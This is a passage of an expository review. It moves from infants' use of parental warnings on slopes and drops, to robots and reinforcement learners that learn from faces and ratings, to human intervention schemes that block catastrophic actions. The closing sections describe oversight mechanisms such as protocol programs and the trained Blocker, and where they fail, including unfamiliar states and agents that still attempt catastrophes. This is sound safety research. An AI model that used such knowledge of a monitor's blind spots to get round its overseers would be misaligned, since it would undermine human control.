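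The same group tested whether infants defer to adults because a slope looks moderately steep or because they are unsure they can manage it. They put 18-month-olds in shoes with slippery Teflon soles, which made even gentle slopes hard to walk down. According to Karasik and colleagues' summary, the infants then treated slopes of 0 to 15° as uncertain and deferred to their mothers on them, even on flat ground, where an infant in ordinary shoes needs no advice. The slopes looked the same as before, so the infants must have been responding to the change in their own abilities.

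### Crawlers and new walkers

At 12 months, some infants have been crawling for months and others have just started to walk, so researchers can compare different levels of experience while holding age constant. In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008) tested 26 crawlers and 25 new walkers, all 12 months old, on the slope procedure. The crawlers had been crawling for about three and a half months, and the walkers had been walking for just over a month.

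The new walkers tried to walk down nearly every slope. On the 50° slope, which none of them could walk down, they tried on roughly three-quarters of trials when encouraged and still on 48% when discouraged. The crawlers tried that slope on 2% of trials. Advice affected crawlers mainly on the gentlest slope, where discouragement cut their attempts from 98% to 75%. On borderline slopes they mostly refused to go, whatever their mothers advised. They had gone down those slopes on 93% of trials when two adults offered toys and cereal, but on only 36% when their mothers alone encouraged them.

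Infants might take an abrupt edge more seriously than a gradual slope, so Karasik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a platform whose far half could drop by 0 to 90 cm. They tested 30 infants in three groups. They found each infant's borderline drop, then tried five drops: 1 cm, 6 cm smaller than the borderline, the borderline itself, 6 cm larger, and 90 cm, which was more than the infants' height.

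| Group | Infants | Average experience | Borderline drop, mean and range | Where advice changed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers, 12 months | 11 | 4.3 months of crawling | 12 cm (6 to 22) | 6 cm below borderline; borderline |
| New walkers, 12 months | 10 | 1.4 months of walking | 5 cm (1 to 10) | Borderline; 90 cm |
| Walkers, 18 months | 9 | 5.4 months of walking | 16 cm (2 to 28) | Borderline only |

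The 18-month-olds behaved as they had on slopes. The crawlers again took their mothers' advice on drops they could easily manage, and this time they also took it on borderline drops. When their mothers discouraged them, they never tried the drop 6 cm beyond the borderline.

The new walkers tried to walk off the 90 cm drop on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 30% when their mothers discouraged them. Six of the ten tried it at least once. At 6 cm above the borderline, they tried slightly more often when discouraged (64%) than when encouraged (55%). Each infant had only one or two trials at each height under each kind of advice, so the difference at 90 cm amounts to about three trials, and the reversal at the smaller drop is weak evidence. The high overall rates are more reliable, because the larger group of new walkers on slopes behaved similarly.

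Infants in all three groups waited almost twice as long before setting off when their mothers discouraged them, even on drops they then went over. Karasik and colleagues infer that infants considered the message at every height but gave it less weight when they thought they could tell for themselves whether the drop was safe. If infants had listened only when their own inspection left them unsure, the delay would have depended on the height alone. A simpler explanation, which Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues suggest for the slopes, is that a shout of "No!" may stop infants before they have worked out what it refers to. Either way, the new walkers who went over the edge had noticed the warning and paused because of it.

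Counting only attempts to crawl or walk also understates how much the older infants listened. On drops they could not walk down, the 18-month-olds refused to walk whatever their mothers advised, but the advice influenced whether they came down at all. When encouraged, they generally found another way down, such as sitting and scooting or backing down feet first, though their mothers never suggested these methods. When discouraged, they stayed at the top about three times as often and used these alternatives half as much. New walkers almost never switched to crawling, although they could have.

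### Combining advice with one's own estimate

A short calculation can reproduce most of this pattern. It is only an illustration, and the researchers did not fit it to their data. Suppose that an infant looks at a slope and forms an estimate $p$ of the chance of getting down safely. The odds of safety are then $p/(1-p)$. Advice multiplies the odds by a factor $k$,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

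where $p'$ is the estimate after hearing the advice. Let $k$ be 4 for encouragement and ¼ for discouragement. A factor of four is what Bayes' rule would recommend for a mother who gives the right advice 80% of the time on safe and unsafe slopes alike, since 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. The infant goes if $p'$ exceeds 0.5.

| Infant's own estimate | After encouragement | After discouragement | What the infant does |
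|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | Goes either way |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Follows the advice |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | Stays either way |

The infant gives the advice the same weight in every row, but the advice changes the decision only in the middle one. With these numbers, advice determines the decision whenever the infant's own estimate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The 18-month-olds followed this pattern, though less neatly, as expected if their estimates varied from trial to trial. The effect of slippery shoes would also fit, with the shoes moving the estimate for a gentle slope from the top row to the middle one.

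Suppose a new walker at a 90 cm drop wrongly puts the chance of safety at 0.95. When the mother shouts a warning, the infant lowers the estimate to 0.83 but still walks off the edge. This infant trusts the mother exactly as much as the experienced infant does, but is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right. Karasik and colleagues report that new walkers fail both to see the danger and to recognise the value of what their mothers are telling them. In this calculation, failing to see the danger is enough on its own to make the infant walk off the edge.

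A new walker who trusted the mother more would make other errors. To stop an infant whose estimate is 0.95, a warning would have to divide the odds by more than 19. But an infant who gave all advice a factor of 20 would refuse safe slopes whenever a parent objected, and would walk off a cliff when a parent encouraged it, because the encouragement would raise an estimate of 0.05 to 0.51. Mothers in these experiments did urge their infants over impossible drops, at the researchers' request, and the experienced infants were right to refuse. Giving extra weight only to warnings would prevent the second error, but the infant would still refuse many safe slopes.

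On slopes, advice affected crawlers at the gentlest setting, where they needed it least, and hardly at all at the borderline. The calculation can account for this if crawlers demand more certainty before they go. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, an infant whose own estimate is 0.95 goes with encouragement and stays with discouragement. An infant whose own estimate is 0.5 stays regardless, because even encouragement raises the estimate only to 0.8. Adolph and colleagues also consider the crawlers overcautious. Their procedure may have underestimated what the crawlers could do, because it counted refusals as failures, and 65% of the crawlers occasionally succeeded on slopes a little steeper than their official limit.

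A threshold that differs between infants is a problem for the calibration account because new walkers may know they will fall and not mind. They fall many times an hour, and in the laboratory someone always catches them. Karasik and colleagues reply that walking infants do become upset after frequent falls and that falls on slopes decline with weeks of practice. Infants tested repeatedly also grow more careful, whereas they would grow bolder if they were relying on the experimenter to catch them.

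Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Adolph and colleagues describe, in which infants faced a 36° slope many times in a row, starting some trials on hands and knees and others upright. The same infants avoided the slope as crawlers and fell down it as walkers, alternating from one trial to the next. An infant who did not mind falling would have gone down the slope in both positions. The infants seem to have learned what they could do when crawling but not yet when walking.

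A strong wish to walk may add to the problem. Some new walkers who reached the edge of a steep slope on their hands and knees stood up and fell. But wanting to walk is a reason to try only if walking might succeed, and on these slopes it could not. Among the new walkers, those with more experience tried fewer of the risky slopes, as expected if practice improves their calibration.

### Whether infants know when they do not know

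The mothers in these experiments gave advice without being asked, so the results show when infants defer to advice but not whether they would have asked for it. To ask at the right moments, an infant has to notice their own uncertainty and then act on it. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) calls these two abilities monitoring and control.

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes. After a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, the infant pointed to a box and got whatever was under it. On some trials a curtain hid the boxes while the experimenter placed the toy, so the infant could only guess. The researchers taught half the infants that they could turn to their parent, who would then help. The parents of the other half did not respond.

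When infants pointed to a box, those who could ask a parent for help chose correctly 66% of the time, against 56% for those who could not. As a share of all trials, both groups gave about as many right answers, but the infants who could ask gave fewer wrong ones, so they were asking for help where they would otherwise have made mistakes. If involving a parent had simply made the game more interesting, they should have given more right answers. Infants who asked often enough for a comparison did so more when they had not seen the object being hidden and, when they had seen it, more after longer delays.

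Fourteen of the 40 infants who learned that they could ask for help never did so, and they did no better than the infants who had no such option. They may have felt sure of themselves, or they may not have understood the game; they tended to know fewer words, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Among the infants whom nobody had taught to ask, 15 sometimes looked at their parent before pointing, but they looked no more often when the task was hard. At 20 months, then, many infants can connect their own uncertainty to asking for help, but in this task they did so only after someone had shown them that help was available.

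Other experiments find a more spontaneous link. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020) studied 30 infants aged 12 months and found that they turned to knowledgeable adults for information. Gweon and Schulz gave 16-month-olds a toy that would not work. The infants asked for help more often when the evidence suggested that they were doing something wrong than when it suggested that the toy was broken and another person could not make it work either.

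Infants' hesitation can reveal doubt even when they do not ask for help. Kim, Sodian and Proust (2020), in *12- and 24-Month-Old Infants’ Search Behavior Under Informational Uncertainty*, hid an object in one of three places and varied how much the infants knew about which one. Infants waited longer before searching when they were less certain of the location. Some were the same age as the new walkers who stepped off the 90 cm drop, so a general inability to register uncertainty is unlikely to explain the falls. The new walkers probably felt no doubt about the drop, because their short experience of walking had not taught them what a dangerous drop looks like when they are upright.

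Psychologists disagree about what infants are doing when they hesitate or ask. *Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* (Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti, 2025) describes two views. One is that infants can already judge their own knowledge in a rudimentary and perhaps unconscious way. The other is that they have only a general tendency to avoid risky choices, and learn to judge their own knowledge later.

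To look for a connection, the researchers gave a memory test to 176 two-year-olds, then tested most of them again a year later and asked how sure they were of each answer. Two-year-olds who looked back and forth more between the two pictures before choosing gave confidence ratings at three that better matched whether they were right, which supports the first view. As a group, however, the three-year-olds were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The test may have been too hard to show a difference. The children chose correctly only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so most of their right answers were probably guesses and should have felt no surer than wrong ones.

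This dispute matters less for a learner's safety than for developmental theory, because an infant who stops or asks whenever a mistake is likely benefits whether or not the infant is conscious of being unsure.

*Growing Communicators* (2026), which recorded toddlers' everyday interactions with their caregivers outside the laboratory, found that toddlers sought information or help about five times an hour, in just over 8% of the interactions they began. Most of these requests probably have nothing to do with danger.

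### Choosing between others' knowledge and one's own

A fixed factor of four represents trust crudely. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several computational accounts of social learning that let the learner adjust it. The learner keeps a running estimate of each source's reliability, based partly on how much that reliability changes over time, and weights social and individual information accordingly. The mother's factor would rise with each warning that proved correct and fall with each false alarm.

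Ying and colleagues object that such a learner treats other people's behaviour as a signal to weigh, without considering what those people want or believe. For example, someone who wants Asian food would be making a mistake by following a knowledgeable crowd to an Italian restaurant. They also point out that attending to others takes time, so a learner has to decide whether it is worthwhile.

They tested their own account on about 300 adults who played a computer game. Players had to reach a treasure chest, which often meant first finding which of several wizards held an amulet that would open a barrier. They lost 3 points for each step and 5 for each approach to a wizard. They could instead lose 1 point to stay put and watch another character take a step. That character usually knew where the amulet was, but might be heading for a different chest.

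According to the model, a player considers every combination $i$ of goal and belief that the other character might have, and gives it a probability $p_i$. The expected cost of watching first is

$$Q=\sum_i p_i\,(c\,T_i+C_i),$$

where $c$ is the cost of watching one step, $T_i$ is the number of steps before the character's path gives the answer away, and $C_i$ is what it would then cost the player to finish. The player watches if $Q$ is lower than the expected cost of setting off at once. Suppose that two wizards are left and a wrong guess would waste 11 points. A guess is wrong half the time, so knowing the answer saves 5.5 points on average. Watching is worthwhile if the character will reveal the answer in four steps, and a waste of points if it will take eight.

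The model closely predicted how long people watched, scoring 0.89 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect. Versions that left out either the reasoning about goals or the comparison of costs scored 0.21 or less. Players sometimes watched a character who did not know where the amulet was instead of the expert. They did this when that character stood next to one of only a few wizards, because its next moves would quickly show whether the wizard had the amulet. Players also watched somewhat more than was best under the model, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

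The same trade-off can be extended to a learner who could ask for advice before acting, although the experiments involved no infants and the other characters in the game never gave advice. In the worked example, an infant whose own estimate is 0.95 goes whatever the mother says, so asking her would take time without changing the decision. An infant whose estimate is 0.5 would gain a lot by asking. A learner who weighs whether asking is worth the time will therefore ask when unsure and go ahead when confident, even if it is wrong. This means that the new walker who is wrongly confident at the top of a 90 cm drop would not look to the mother for advice.

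## How a machine can learn what an expression or a rating means

A learner can use a warning only if it can tell that the warning is negative and what it refers to. Many infants can do both by 12 months when they can see a face and hear a voice. A robot's camera supplies only an array of brightness values, in which a frown is a small change near the eyebrows. Nothing in the array marks the frown as bad or connects it to a toy on the table. Designers can program those links by hand, but several groups have tried to build machines that learn them, and some of the earliest attempts were modeled on infants.

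### Leonardo's three systems

Leonardo is a robot built at the MIT Media Lab with an expressive face. *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, 2005) describes how Leonardo's systems for facial imitation, shared attention and affective memory work together to let the robot use a person's reaction to a new object.

The robot Leonardo learns the value of an expression by imitating it. Leonardo first makes random faces, holding each for about four seconds, while a person copies them. If the person's face moves within a couple of seconds of the robot's, the software treats the movement as imitation and stores the two poses as a pair. Small neural networks, one for each eye region and one for the mouth, learn from these pairs to convert the person's expression into the joint angles that would produce it on Leonardo's face. After about five minutes, Leonardo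 starts copying the person.

Copying an expression also changes the robot's internal state, which includes valence (how positive or negative the state is) and arousal. The designers built in the link between making a face and entering the matching state because experiments had found that posing an expression can produce the emotion in people. According to MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo*, the robot also treats soothing speech as positive from the start, and can classify speech from features as simple as average pitch. Leonardo therefore learns that a smile is good by copying smiles, often while it hears a pleasant voice.

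The shared attention system gives each object votes and picks the one with the highest total as the referent. An object gains votes whenever the robot or the person is looking at it. It loses votes when neither is, and loses more when they are looking at another object. Leonardo needs a running total because it has to look away from a toy to see the person's face. If it linked the emotion to whatever was in view, it would link the person's fear to the person. Suppose a toy gains three votes for each step of looking and loses one for each step without looking. After ten steps of looking it has 30 votes, and a five-step glance at the person's face leaves it with 25.

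The affective memory combines these results. When the robot meets an object with no stored value, it enters a state of uncertainty, which makes it look at the person's face. It reads the expression and stores the value with the referent. It explores the object if the value is positive and avoids it if the value is negative, both then and at later encounters.

Psychologists disagree about why infants look up, but the robot Leonardo is designed to look up for information when it is uncertain and to act on the response. However, it does this only for objects that have no stored value, so it would not check again if a pan that was cold yesterday were hot today.

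### An imitation game with less built in

In *Development of joint attention and social referencing* (2011), Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister tried a simpler design. Their robot does not represent the person as an agent, and it learns because the person responds to its expressions. In *Development of first social referencing skills* (2014), the same researchers argued that recognising expressions and social referencing can both emerge from a simple sensorimotor system with no part dedicated to social interaction.

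Their method also relies on an imitation game. The robot enters an internal state, such as anger, and makes the matching face, which the person copies. A neural network picks out details of the camera image, predicts the robot's state from them and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. The robot's own state serves as the label for each image, so nobody has to label them by hand. When the person later frowns spontaneously, the image evokes the state paired with that face during the game. That state can then regulate what the robot does with an object, as Leonardo's stored values do.

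In *Teaching a Robot to Read Faces*, d'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues (2025) tested a recent version of the game. Eighteen people copied five expressions made by a robot head called Ferdinand, five times each. That should give 450 images, but the paper reports 250, so some may be missing from the analysis. Ferdinand learned quickly and recognised about 70% of expressions, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy fell to about 35% when the researchers restricted its attention to the mouth after training, and was just under 50% when they restricted it during training as well.

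Other systems may well do better than 70%, since d'Urso and colleagues chose the game because it resembles how children learn, rather than using deep networks built for high performance. But average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a robot would heed a warning, because a robot that mistook anger for sadness might still hold back, while one that mistook it for happiness would go ahead. Ferdinand's five expressions were happiness, sadness, surprise, anger and a neutral face. They did not include fear, the only expression in the 1985 cliff experiment that kept every infant from crossing.

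In *Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning*, researchers connected a head that reads facial expressions to a mobile robot and compared two ways of using the signal. In the first, the experimenter's expression served as a rating of what the robot was doing, and the robot gradually learned to reach a goal from anywhere in its surroundings. In the second, the expression served as a rating of the robot's location. The robot very quickly learned to avoid a place it associated with the experimenter's anger, but this method did not seem suited to teaching it to reach a goal.

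The difference makes sense, because the robot must learn the right movement from many starting points to reach a goal, but needs only one association to avoid a place. Warnings may be easier to teach than directions. However, the robot learned about its immediate surroundings, so it had to go near the bad place first. This is acceptable for a puddle but not for an unguarded stairwell, unless the robot can recognise the stairwell from a safe distance.

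### Learning to look where someone else looks

Leonardo looks at a person when it is uncertain because its designers programmed it to. A learner might instead discover from experience that looking at people is useful. Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues used RL in *Gaze following* (2006) to simulate how infants could learn to look where their caregiver is looking.

In the simulation, an infant and a caregiver face each other, with ten regions around them. One region holds something interesting, which stays put for at least a second and then moves at random. Each time it moves, the caregiver has a 75% chance of looking at its new location and otherwise looks elsewhere. The infant gets a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver or the interesting thing and 0 for looking at an empty region. The reward fades while the infant keeps looking at one thing and recovers when it looks away. One part of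 the program learns when to shift the infant's gaze, and another learns where to shift it.

The simulated infant first learned to keep looking back at the caregiver's face. It learned to follow the caregiver's gaze later and more slowly, and its average reward rose as it did so. It also learned to follow gaze when several interesting things were present at once, but this took longer because it sometimes found one where the caregiver was not looking and learned a false association.

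Looking at the caregiver is worthwhile even when the face is no longer rewarding, because the caregiver's gaze predicts where a reward will be. The program counts a reward one step away as 0.8 times an immediate one. In a simplified calculation, an infant who looks at the caregiver for no reward, and then looks where the caregiver is looking, can expect a total reward of about 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. An infant who looks at two random regions can expect 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

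Experiments with real infants give this account some support. Corkum and Moore trained 8-month-olds to follow an adult's gaze by showing them something interesting whenever they followed it. But infants were harder to train to look the opposite way, so Corkum and Moore concluded that simple learning could not be the whole explanation. Triesch and colleagues reply that some of the infants may already have been following gaze a little, and that a turning head draws an infant's eyes in the same direction.

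In *A Reinforcement Learning Model of Gaze Following*, Jasso (2007) used a similar model to reproduce the order of development seen in several experiments. Infants rely on the direction of the head before they use the eyes, and they follow gaze to visible objects before things outside their view. This shows that learning from rewards could produce gaze following, but not that infants learn it this way.

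The same reasoning extends to social referencing if the caregiver's expression predicts whether an object is pleasant to touch. Suppose half of all new objects give a reward of 1 and half give −1, and the caregiver's expression is right 80% of the time. A learner who touches everything averages 0. A learner who looks at the caregiver first and touches only after a smile will touch half the objects. It averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for each object it touches, or 0.3 across all objects. Discounting for the extra step reduces this to 0.24, which is still more than 0, so the learner would come to check the caregiver's face without seeking comfort or having any idea of what the caregiver knows.

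The drawback of learning this way is that a frown means nothing to the learner until something unpleasant has followed it. The learner must therefore touch some of the objects that the caregiver frowned at, which does little harm if the object is a slice of lemon. The frown can then protect the learner at a staircase only if the learner generalizes from lemons to stairs. The standard gaze simulation could not be used to test this because it had no negative rewards.

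In these simulations, a person's face is rewarding in itself, at least until the infant tires of it. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a virtual infant only for satisfying its own curiosity. A scripted caregiver started a game whenever the infant pointed at a ball or at the caregiver. An infant rewarded for novelty set off a game in 91% of episodes, compared with 39% for one that moved at random. Other kinds of curiosity worked less well, and an infant rewarded for recent progress in learning set off a game in only 14%. Curiosity can therefore get an agent to engage with a caregiver before it knows how the caregiver can be useful. But this caregiver never showed approval or alarm, so the infant had no signal to interpret.

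### When the signal is a gesture or a word

*The SocialAI School* includes a task in which "cold", "warm" and "hot" guide an agent towards a reward, and others in which a simulated peer points. The peers follow scripts, so researchers can change one part of a situation and keep the rest the same. The designers recommend testing agents in situations they did not meet in training, to distinguish a general social skill from a narrow habit. For example, an agent could do well in training by learning that a raised left arm means "open the red box". This habit would be useless in a room with a lever and no boxes, but an agent that had learned to act on whatever the peer points at would try the lever.

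*The SocialAI School* describes an experiment in which Ndousse and colleagues trained an RL agent among experts and also trained it to predict what it would observe next. The agent then adapted to a new environment by learning from an expert there. It had apparently learned to use other agents as a source of information, as well as learning the layout of its training environments. Learning from warnings requires the same kind of transfer, since warnings matter most in situations the learner has never met. But the agent could see what to do by watching the expert, whereas a learner can infer from a gasp only that something is wrong.

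### Ratings and faces as training feedback

A button marked "bad" removes half of the difficulty, because the agent does not have to work out the value of the signal. It still has to work out which action the person meant. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone developed with clicker training for animals in mind, lets a person train an agent entirely by pressing such buttons. The agent learns to predict how the person would rate each action in each state, and takes the action with the best predicted rating. In the simplest version, after a rating $h$ for action $a$ in state $s$, it updates its prediction $\hat H$ by

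$$\hat H(s,a)\leftarrow \hat H(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl(h-\hat H(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the prediction starts at 0, a rating of −1 lowers it to −0.5 and a second lowers it to −0.75. Ferdinand's network corrects its guesses about expressions in much the same way.

TAMER considers only the next rating, because a person who rates a move can already take its likely consequences into account. This is useful for safety because a person can give a robot −1 for stepping towards a staircase before it has ever fallen down one.

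*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes COACH, a later method by MacGlashan and colleagues that interprets ratings differently. It assumes that people praise an action less as the agent gets better at it. Under TAMER, fading praise would lower the predicted rating, as if the action had become worse. COACH instead treats a rating as a comparison with how the agent currently behaves, so praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and a neutral response to an action the agent has already mastered changes nothing.

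People also get tired of giving feedback. In several TAMER experiments, they gave plenty early on and very little later. This makes silence hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. Loftin and colleagues wrote algorithms that infer a trainer's teaching strategy and use it to learn from silence. These learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number.

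Making a facial expression takes less effort than pressing a button, so Li and colleagues investigated whether expressions could replace buttons. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in a version of the Mario video game. The researchers filmed everyone and told some visitors that their expressions would help to train the character, but only keypresses did, because reading faces in real time was too difficult in a busy museum.

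Afterwards the researchers used recordings of 498 visitors to train a network to predict from a face whether the accompanying keypress was positive or negative. It did better on visitors who knew they were supposed to use their faces, because they tended to exaggerate, and better still when those visitors were also competing with each other. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted ratings alone. These conditions were favourable because the network learned from moments when people had already decided to give feedback, and its best results came from people who were partly acting.

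A smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or even frustration, so a fixed table that converts expressions into ratings will sometimes be wrong. Arakawa and colleagues used such a table in DQN-TAMER, which combines TAMER with learning from the environment's reward. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network on recordings to do the conversion.

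Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care about it. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. A network then learned to predict the taxi's reward from a short stretch of their facial and head movements. It received no information about what the taxi was doing, so the researchers could also use it on other tasks.

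Cui and colleagues first checked whether people could do this. The six researchers watched the recordings alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Their agreement with the true ranking averaged 0.21, where guessing would average 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. This corresponds to ordering about 60% of the pairs of objects correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Only one researcher did clearly better than chance, scoring 0.57, or about 78% of the pairs. Spontaneous facial expressions evidently contain some information about what the taxi had just hit, but even people who know what to look for struggle to extract it.

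The trained network ranked the objects using recorded reactions and improved the taxi's behaviour using live ones. It also ranked a robot arm's attempts to sort cans for recycling, using the faces of people who watched them. Cui and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The 14 people who watched the arm had also watched the taxi, so the arm result is better evidence of transfer to a new task than to new people.

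### Turning feedback into a warning

Ratings and facial reactions usually come after an action, so an agent that learns from them may already have come to harm, for example by falling down stairs. To work as a warning, the same signal has to come before the action, and the agent has to connect it with what it is about to do.

Cui and colleagues note that people react after a variable delay or in anticipation of an event. Someone watching the taxi head for a parked car, for example, might wince before it hits. An agent that treats every reaction as a judgment of its last action would learn the wrong lesson from these early reactions. Suppose that a parent gasps as a robot lifts its foot over the top stair. If the robot attributes the gasp to its previous step, it will learn that walking along the landing is bad and will still lower its foot onto the stair.

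To avoid this, the robot could pause before an unfamiliar or irreversible action, long enough for a person to react and for its software to interpret the person's expression. Pausing for a second or two at the top of a staircase would barely delay the robot, but pausing before every motor command would make walking impossible. Alternatively, an agent could show someone what it plans to do and wait for a rating before acting.

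Veeriah and colleagues' "face valuing", which Li and colleagues also describe, comes closest to making an expression predictive. The agent learns how much future reward to expect from the face it currently sees, so a displeased look can affect its next choice before anyone presses a button. In a grip-selection task, this reduced the explicit feedback the user had to give. The results were preliminary and came from a single, well-trained user.

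Once a TAMER agent has enough ratings, it can also predict how the person would rate an action before taking it, which gives it a kind of warning. This warning can fail for actions that nobody has rated. If predictions start at 0 and the person has criticised every familiar move, the agent will choose the one move it has never tried, which might be stepping off the edge. A safer agent would wait or ask when it has no ratings for similar actions.

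These systems had little to lose in their tests, as the table shows.

| Test | What the signal concerned | Cost of a wrong act |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | New toys | None |
| Ferdinand | The expression itself | Copying the wrong face |
| Mobile robot | A place that made the experimenter look angry | Entering a place that was not itself dangerous |
| Simulated gaze following | Where to look | A moment without reward |
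| SocialAI tasks | Where to go or what to use | Failing a simulated task |
| Mario game | The character's moves | Playing badly |
| Simulated taxi | Pick-ups and crashes | Up to 5 points, and lower pay for the observer |
| Can sorting | A robot arm's fixed movements | None, since the arm had no choice |

Harmless tasks are a sensible place to learn what a frown means. The imitation games suit this especially well because the robot can learn the value of an expression before it meets any danger, whereas a robot that learned from rewards would first have to encounter some of the bad outcomes that frowns predict. Neither kind of training shows whether the robot would stop the first time it reached a real staircase.

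That would also depend on what the robot does when it cannot read a face. If it keeps going unless it sees alarm, it takes a step whenever it misses a warning. If it waits for clear encouragement, it stays at the top when it misses a signal, and it would go down against a warning only if it mistook a frown for a smile.

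## Stopping a dangerous action before it happens

A robot that misreads an overseer's frown may still walk off the top of a staircase. In an intervention, the overseer stops or replaces the action before it takes effect, so the robot doesn't have to interpret a signal. Safety then depends on how well the overseer recognises danger rather than on what the learner has understood.

### A person between the agent and its environment

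In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) proposed a "protocol program" that sits between an RL agent and its environment and lets a person change the actions, states and rewards that pass between them. The program treats the agent as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm. For the same reason, the agent cannot send the person useful queries, and the person cannot adapt the help to what the agent has already learned.

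In their example, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 1 point and lava pits that carry a 200-point penalty. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program sends no action to the environment. It returns the agent's current square as the next state, with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told that a person intervened, so it can't distinguish the lava from a wall that carries a penalty. The program also stores the forbidden move in a table. Once the agent has tried every such move, the table is complete and the human can "retire".

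The overseer can be fairly inaccurate. Suppose that the overseer's estimate of each action's long-term value is wrong by at most $\beta$, and that the overseer blocks only actions rated more than $2\beta$ below the top-rated one. The best action $a^*$ always gets through, because at worst the overseer rates it $\beta$ too low and another action $\beta$ too high. Any other action $a$ that gets through in state $s$ satisfies

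$$Q^*(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*(s,a^*)-4\beta,$$

where $Q^*$ is the true value. The $4\beta$ consists of the permitted gap of $2\beta$ plus an error of $\beta$ on each action. An overseer whose estimates were off by up to 10 points could let through a move 40 points worse than the best, but would still block every step into the lava. Crude judgement is enough here because a catastrophe is so much worse than an ordinary mistake.

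Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, after making it catastrophic to move the paddle too fast. An unprotected agent eventually learned to stay under the speed limit, but its total reward over 400,000 actions was about five times worse than the protected agent's. No person took part, because a few lines of code could check the paddle's speed, but most dangers are harder to detect.

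### Human intervention RL

Saunders and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, put real people in the loop and replaced the table with a classifier that could generalise to new situations. Their scheme, human intervention RL, works as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent proposes an action $a$.
2. The human passes it on or, if it is catastrophic, sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead.
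3. After a replacement, the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward that the safe action earned.
4. The computer stores $s$, $a$ and the human's decision.
5. The researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict the human's decision from $s$ and $a$.
6. When the Blocker does well on examples kept out of its training, the human leaves and the Blocker takes over permanently.

Without the penalty in step 3, when the agent proposed a dangerous action and the human substituted a sensible one, the reward for the human's action would reinforce the agent's dangerous proposal.

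The Blocker scores each proposed action and stops it if the score is above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold. Because this also stops many harmless actions, they suggest then raising the threshold, but only until the agent can learn its task.

They tried the scheme on three Atari games, for which they had to invent the catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Other catastrophes are harder to block because the decisive error comes much earlier. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans gives the example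 of a truck speeding on a slippery road and suggests blocking well before the danger point, which also leaves room for human error.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame for 4.5 hours with the games slowed down so that they could react. The Blocker then supervised for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. In each game, an agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes. With the human and then the Blocker supervising, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At that rate, an agent would still die about 100 times in every million frames of training. The Blocker was unreliable in states unlike those in its training data.

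The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that had not been used in its training. One of these had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. A company could therefore train one Blocker and use it to protect several agents, as long as they encounter similar situations.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the initial period of human oversight. These agents had to cause some catastrophes to learn from them. Their catastrophe rate fell to a low level and stayed there rather than reaching zero, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it.

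The researchers suspected that the agent either sometimes picked a bad action at random or kept forgetting what it had learned. To find out which, they counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action while the Blocker was active.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
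| Always its top-rated action | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

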